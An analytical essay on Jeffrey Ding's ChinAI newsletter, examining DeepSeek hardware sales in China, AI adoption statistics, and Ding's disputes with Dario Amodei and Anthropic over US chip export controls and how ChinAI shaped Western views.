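### DeepSeek in a box

After January 2025, the Western press described a rush to adopt DeepSeek. The *Financial Times* wrote of a nationwide push to put its models in hospitals and local governments, and a Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" them by early March. In July, Ding's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* drew on an article by Leiphone's Erica Zhao to explain that such organisations installed a model by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server that arrives with DeepSeek already loaded.

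Sellers bundled the model with hardware partly because many Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software alone. Ding put this reluctance down partly to widespread piracy in the 2000s. The leading sellers, such as H3C and a subsidiary of the server maker Inspur, also had long-standing contacts at state-owned enterprises and banks. Zhao concluded that these relationships protected the sellers' business better than anything else.

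By summer, the market had cooled. Zhao asked many people in the industry about repeat orders and found only one leading vendor that had any, from a research institute that ordered two more machines. Yang Fei, a salesperson, said that even enquiries from people who never ordered had fallen since April, from hundreds a day to little more than ten. According to Zhao's headline, the full-size version of DeepSeek was selling poorly, while vendors competed for scattered orders of cheaper machines.

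Ding drew three explanations from the article:

- Vendors often announced that a machine worked with some application as soon as they had a deal, then spent months on the real testing and adjustment. Ding begged readers not to take "fluffy announcements at face value".
- Customers found it hard to connect the machines to their own data and systems. In large hospitals, a machine might not support enough simultaneous users, and small hospitals often had outdated computer systems.
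- Many early buyers mainly wanted to be able to say that they had adopted DeepSeek. They paid little attention to software or to whether a smaller version would have given better value.

Zhao illustrated the last point with some investment funds that spent hundreds of thousands on a machine just to try it and "catch up on the fun". Finadium's *ChinAI*, a summary for financial professionals, highlighted this example.

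This is good evidence that official counts of deployments exaggerated how much people were using DeepSeek. It also fits almost exactly the problem in issue #236, where Wang Feng wanted a model fitted to his company's knowledge. Two years later, Zhao reported that the successful machines combined specialised models with users' own data. Huang Zhong, an executive in the business, told her that "One Deep Seek is obviously not enough" because many industries need several models for different tasks.

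It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's adoption across China, which is what Ding's title refers to. Ding relied on salespeople's impressions and gave no total for machines sold. He also looked only at machine sales, though anyone could download the models, use the company's own app or rent access through a cloud service. Zhao's sources would have seen a customer who cancelled a machine and rented access instead as a lost sale, even though that customer was still using DeepSeek.

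Another problem is that Zhao was writing only six months or so after R1 came out. By Ding's own theory, important technologies take decades to spread through any economy, so a disappointing half-year could not show that China was slower than other countries. Issue #321 included no comparison with American or European firms.

A survey by the research firm Gartner reportedly found a much faster change, with the share of firms in Greater China using generative AI rising from about 8% to 43% in under a year. But a company where only one department uses a chatbot could count as a user in such a survey, so the share could rise this much even if most firms use the technology very little.

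Figures for individuals in 2026 look closer to Ding's account. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025, a lower share than in the United States and other major markets, according to The Wire China. In a population of about 1.4 billion, that is roughly 230 million people, far fewer than the 564 million registered users the regulator announced in 2024. Both numbers can be right if many people registered with several services or signed up once and never returned.

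Microsoft's figure may miss people who use adapted copies of DeepSeek or Qwen, whom The Wire China noted researchers cannot easily count. Companies may also overcount users by including people who never chose to use the AI features in popular apps. Chinese companies evidently thought they could still win more users. Around the lunar new year in February 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and others spent heavily on giveaways to attract people to their AI products, until the market regulator told them to rein in their promotions.

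Of the three words in Ding's title, "shallow" has the best support, because Zhao's sources described buyers who installed DeepSeek without a clear use for it. "Narrow" fairly describes the market for the machines, but DeepSeek also reached people through apps and cloud services. "Slow" is the most doubtful. Adoption by individuals trails the American level, but the Gartner figures, if accurate, show that Chinese firms began using generative AI quickly.

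## What ChinAI changed in Western views of Chinese AI

China specialists value ChinAI, and Ding has taken its main themes to television, policy magazines and the US Senate. There is much less evidence that the newsletter changed Western views of Chinese AI. American controls on chip exports, which he has repeatedly criticised, are still in place.

### Praise and citations

When The Wire China (2024) interviewed Ding about his book, it introduced ChinAI as "an indispensable source for news and analysis" on China's AI industry. The year before, an interviewer for the magazine *Asterisk* told Ding it was "a great newsletter". Interviewers tend to be kind to their guests, so these remarks are evidence of little more than a good reputation.

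Other writers have drawn on Ding's academic work. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, cited his book in a critique of chip controls that rejects the idea of an AI race with a finish line. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, published a piece on his article about why Americans may overrate Chinese technology. In 2026 the podcast Sinica introduced a panel on US-China rivalry by contrasting a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) with what Ding calls a "diffusion marathon". His ideas about diffusion have clearly entered policy debates, but readers could have encountered them outside ChinAI.

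In issue #297, published in January 2025, Ding (2025) let readers vote for a Chinese article about AI-generated fake news taking over a family group chat. A week later, he linked to an English translation on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The timing suggests that the translator found the article through ChinAI, but an article about family chats has little bearing on how Westerners judge China's strength in AI.

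### Ding's claims in 2023

Ding has also taken his findings to policymakers, especially in 2023. At the time, opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argued that new rules would let China get ahead. Ding and Jenny Xiao's review of 26 Chinese language models that spring gave him material for a reply. In June, they and Helen Toner of CSET argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans overestimated Chinese AI and that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Ding testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee in September. He and the journalist Karen Hao also discussed the "What about China?" argument with the podcast hosts Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin in *The AI ‘Race’*, and the podcast recommended the review in its episode notes.

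The claim that China lagged was right in 2023 but soon became outdated. In SuperCLUE's figures for that May, the best Chinese model was about 30% behind the best foreign one. By July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that China's AI capabilities "genuinely compete at the global frontier". In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 performed at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out that February and March. That is a lag of a few months, though Anthropic had by then built a stronger model, Mythos.

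Anyone who concluded from Ding's 2023 work that China was safely behind was badly prepared for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek does not refute his broader theory, which is about how widely a country uses a technology.

The claim about regulation is harder to judge. Chinese labs closed most of the gap while the United States had no general federal law on advanced models, so light regulation was not enough to preserve the American lead. We don't know what strict American rules would have done. The best evidence for Ding's side is that Chinese labs made that progress despite China's Interim Measures. This evidence is also limited, because regulators had softened the draft measures considerably.

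### The case for chip controls

The dispute over chips is a good test of Ding's influence because he took a clear position and some well-connected people took the opposite one. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chip-making equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models. In issue #233, in August 2023, Ding discussed curbs on American investment in China and argued that promoting American technology matters more than restricting China's. About a year later, in *Sour or Sweet Grapes?*, he called the American approach to the "chip war" unstrategic.

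DeepSeek made the argument more urgent. In December 2024, the company reported training a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). It released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Many people concluded that US export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently.

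Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in an essay that January. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls steadily, so a cheap model that nearly matches slightly older American ones roughly fits the trend. Labs spend the savings on training stronger models, so the demand for chips keeps growing. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems, at least for a while. He feared that if China did get them, it would direct more talent and money to military uses and take a commanding lead.

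In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to join the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier. He argued that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. He saw no conflict between this view and his earlier warnings about an AI race, because he worried most about a race between equals.

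Heim and Huang also defended the controls, arguing that real limits on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. Under the first version of the rules, Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a chip it had designed to fall just within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its models on H800s. Researchers at RAND wanted smarter controls rather than none. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), which Ding linked to in issue #312, also defended the controls.

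In a 2026 paper, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated American-side production for the year at about 6.89 million chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. It estimated that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would make 62,000 to 160,000. By these estimates, the American side would make at least 43 times as much as Huawei. The institute also noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had themselves described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint.

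These figures make it hard to argue that the controls do nothing. They don't show whether the controls achieve their purpose, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage, and nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited chips. Critics of the controls can credit the labs' progress to efficient Chinese engineers, while defenders can blame poor enforcement, which the Hudson Institute criticised, or distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese labs of distillation.

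### Ding's replies to Amodei and Anthropic

Ding answered Amodei on 3 February 2025 in issue #298, "A Rejoinder on DeepSeek and export controls". He objected especially to the timeline, joking that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "always two years away from being two years away". Since he began working on AI governance in 2017, he had consistently heard that AGI was two years off.

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and other democracies have a commanding lead in AI, and in the other, China's Communist Party is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic argued that the first outcome requires tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. About two weeks later, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI issue #360), Ding listed seven assumptions in the paper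 that he considered unfounded. He compared the company's confidence to religious dogma.

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will transform national power. Ding accepts that controls may have benefits but argues that they also push China to develop its own advanced chips and move supply chains beyond the reach of later controls. If the transformation comes within two or three years, those side effects will come too late to matter much. If it takes more than a decade, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the United States may have given up lasting influence for a short delay.

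Anthropic claims in its paper that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also challenged Anthropic's evidence from Ukraine, where military development cycles have shrunk to weeks, because he thought the use of AI in drones there was overhyped.

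Ding's most interesting example is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code, and their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked. Ding argued that a whole economy or army would need far longer to make such changes. But the example also supports Anthropic's position, since a small team had already changed how it worked and built a product that way. Earlier technologies could not help people reorganise around them in this way, so their history may be a poor guide to AI.

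The joke about timelines is the weakest part of Ding's case. Amodei's original forecast covered 2026 and 2027, a period still under way when Ding mocked the forecast, and AI has continued to improve very quickly. Ding also treated 2028 as a postponed date for transformative AI, but Anthropic's paper compares two political outcomes for that year.

His argument was stronger when he questioned whether China would win on adoption if its models matched American ones. China has strong cloud computing companies, for example, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. Ding also doubted that the world would divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American start-up, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship.

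Ding's last three replies, which he put in footnotes, are more mixed:

- Anthropic warned that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding saw "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI labs. But he cited a study that found the rules ambiguous, and he doubted that AI would help attackers more than defenders.
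- On distillation, he warned that broadly worded measures could hurt American developers, then pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. The settlement may make Anthropic an awkward critic, but it has no bearing on how much Chinese labs depend on American models.
- Anthropic argued that a close race would discourage responsible development. Ding cited a theoretical paper in which adding competitors makes a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but can make it safer at higher ones. He also thought chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, though he allowed that they might be worth that cost.

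Ding was disappointed that Anthropic's paper had not produced more debate. He thought many of the people best placed to criticise it, including former Biden administration officials who had shaped AI policy, now worked for the company or hoped to.

### Misperception in both countries

Ding is also concerned about false beliefs within China. Issue #292, from December 2024, treated Chinese misreadings of American strategy as part of what ChinAI called a "misperception spiral" in technology policy. In international relations, a spiral begins when one government mistakes another's defensive steps for aggression and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the other's fears.

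Chinese reactions to Amodei show how such a spiral might work. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* includes translated WeChat posts about his interview. One writer agreed that AI safety matters but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another complained of double standards. In 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 startled Silicon Valley, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry also complained of double standards and AI hegemonism, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

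The Chinese critics are partly right, since Anthropic openly wants democracies to have a commanding lead. Some Western writers share their suspicion of the industry's motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used rivalry with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial made much the same accusation. Ding's complaint that it was too crude is fair in one respect, because the companies and investors do not all want the same policies. The investor Marc Andreessen invoked China in an essay against AI safety regulation, while Anthropic invokes it to argue for tighter government controls on chips.

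### Why ChinAI's own effect is hard to isolate

Even if Western opinion had moved towards Ding's, it would be hard to credit ChinAI with the change, because many other groups bring Chinese writing on AI to English readers. China Law Translate covers legislation. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China. DigiChina, a Stanford project, worked with others at the university on Meinhardt and colleagues' study of Chinese open-weight models. CSET translates official documents, including a government plan for industrial AI data. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) lists that plan among picks from Scout, a tool for finding Chinese technology news. In *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, a Chinese engineer rebuts Amodei, arguing that export controls alone cannot decide who wins.

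These groups also use one another's work. Ding linked to Scout in issue #292, to a glossary of Chinese technical terms from CSET and ETO in #291, and to Concordia's newsletter in #315. According to *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, ChinaTalk translated an interview with Liang Wenfeng in November 2024, a month before Ding recommended the one he had found through Import AI. An analyst who knew Liang's views by the new year could have learned them from ChinaTalk, Import AI or ChinAI.

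Ding also wrote about DeepSeek early, but he wasn't the reason most people noticed it. He published issue #296, "DeepSeek goes left, ModelBest goes right", about DeepSeek and another Chinese AI company, on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. His subscribers could read about DeepSeek a week before its app overtook ChatGPT and Ding appeared on CNN to discuss it. According to a CSIS report, few people in the West "aside from obsessive AI professionals" had heard of the company six months earlier. The app and the fall in technology shares brought DeepSeek to the attention of far more people than any newsletter could reach.

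Convincing evidence of ChinAI's influence would show that a fact first reached English readers through the newsletter and then changed someone's judgement. Finadium's summary of issue #321 is partial evidence, but it does not show that any investor changed their mind.

A reader's comment under ChinAI issue #360 is the clearest statement that Ding changed someone's mind. The reader wrote that Ding's book had "shaped my perspective on the diffusion of AI", then criticised the issue for barely considering that AI might soon improve itself.
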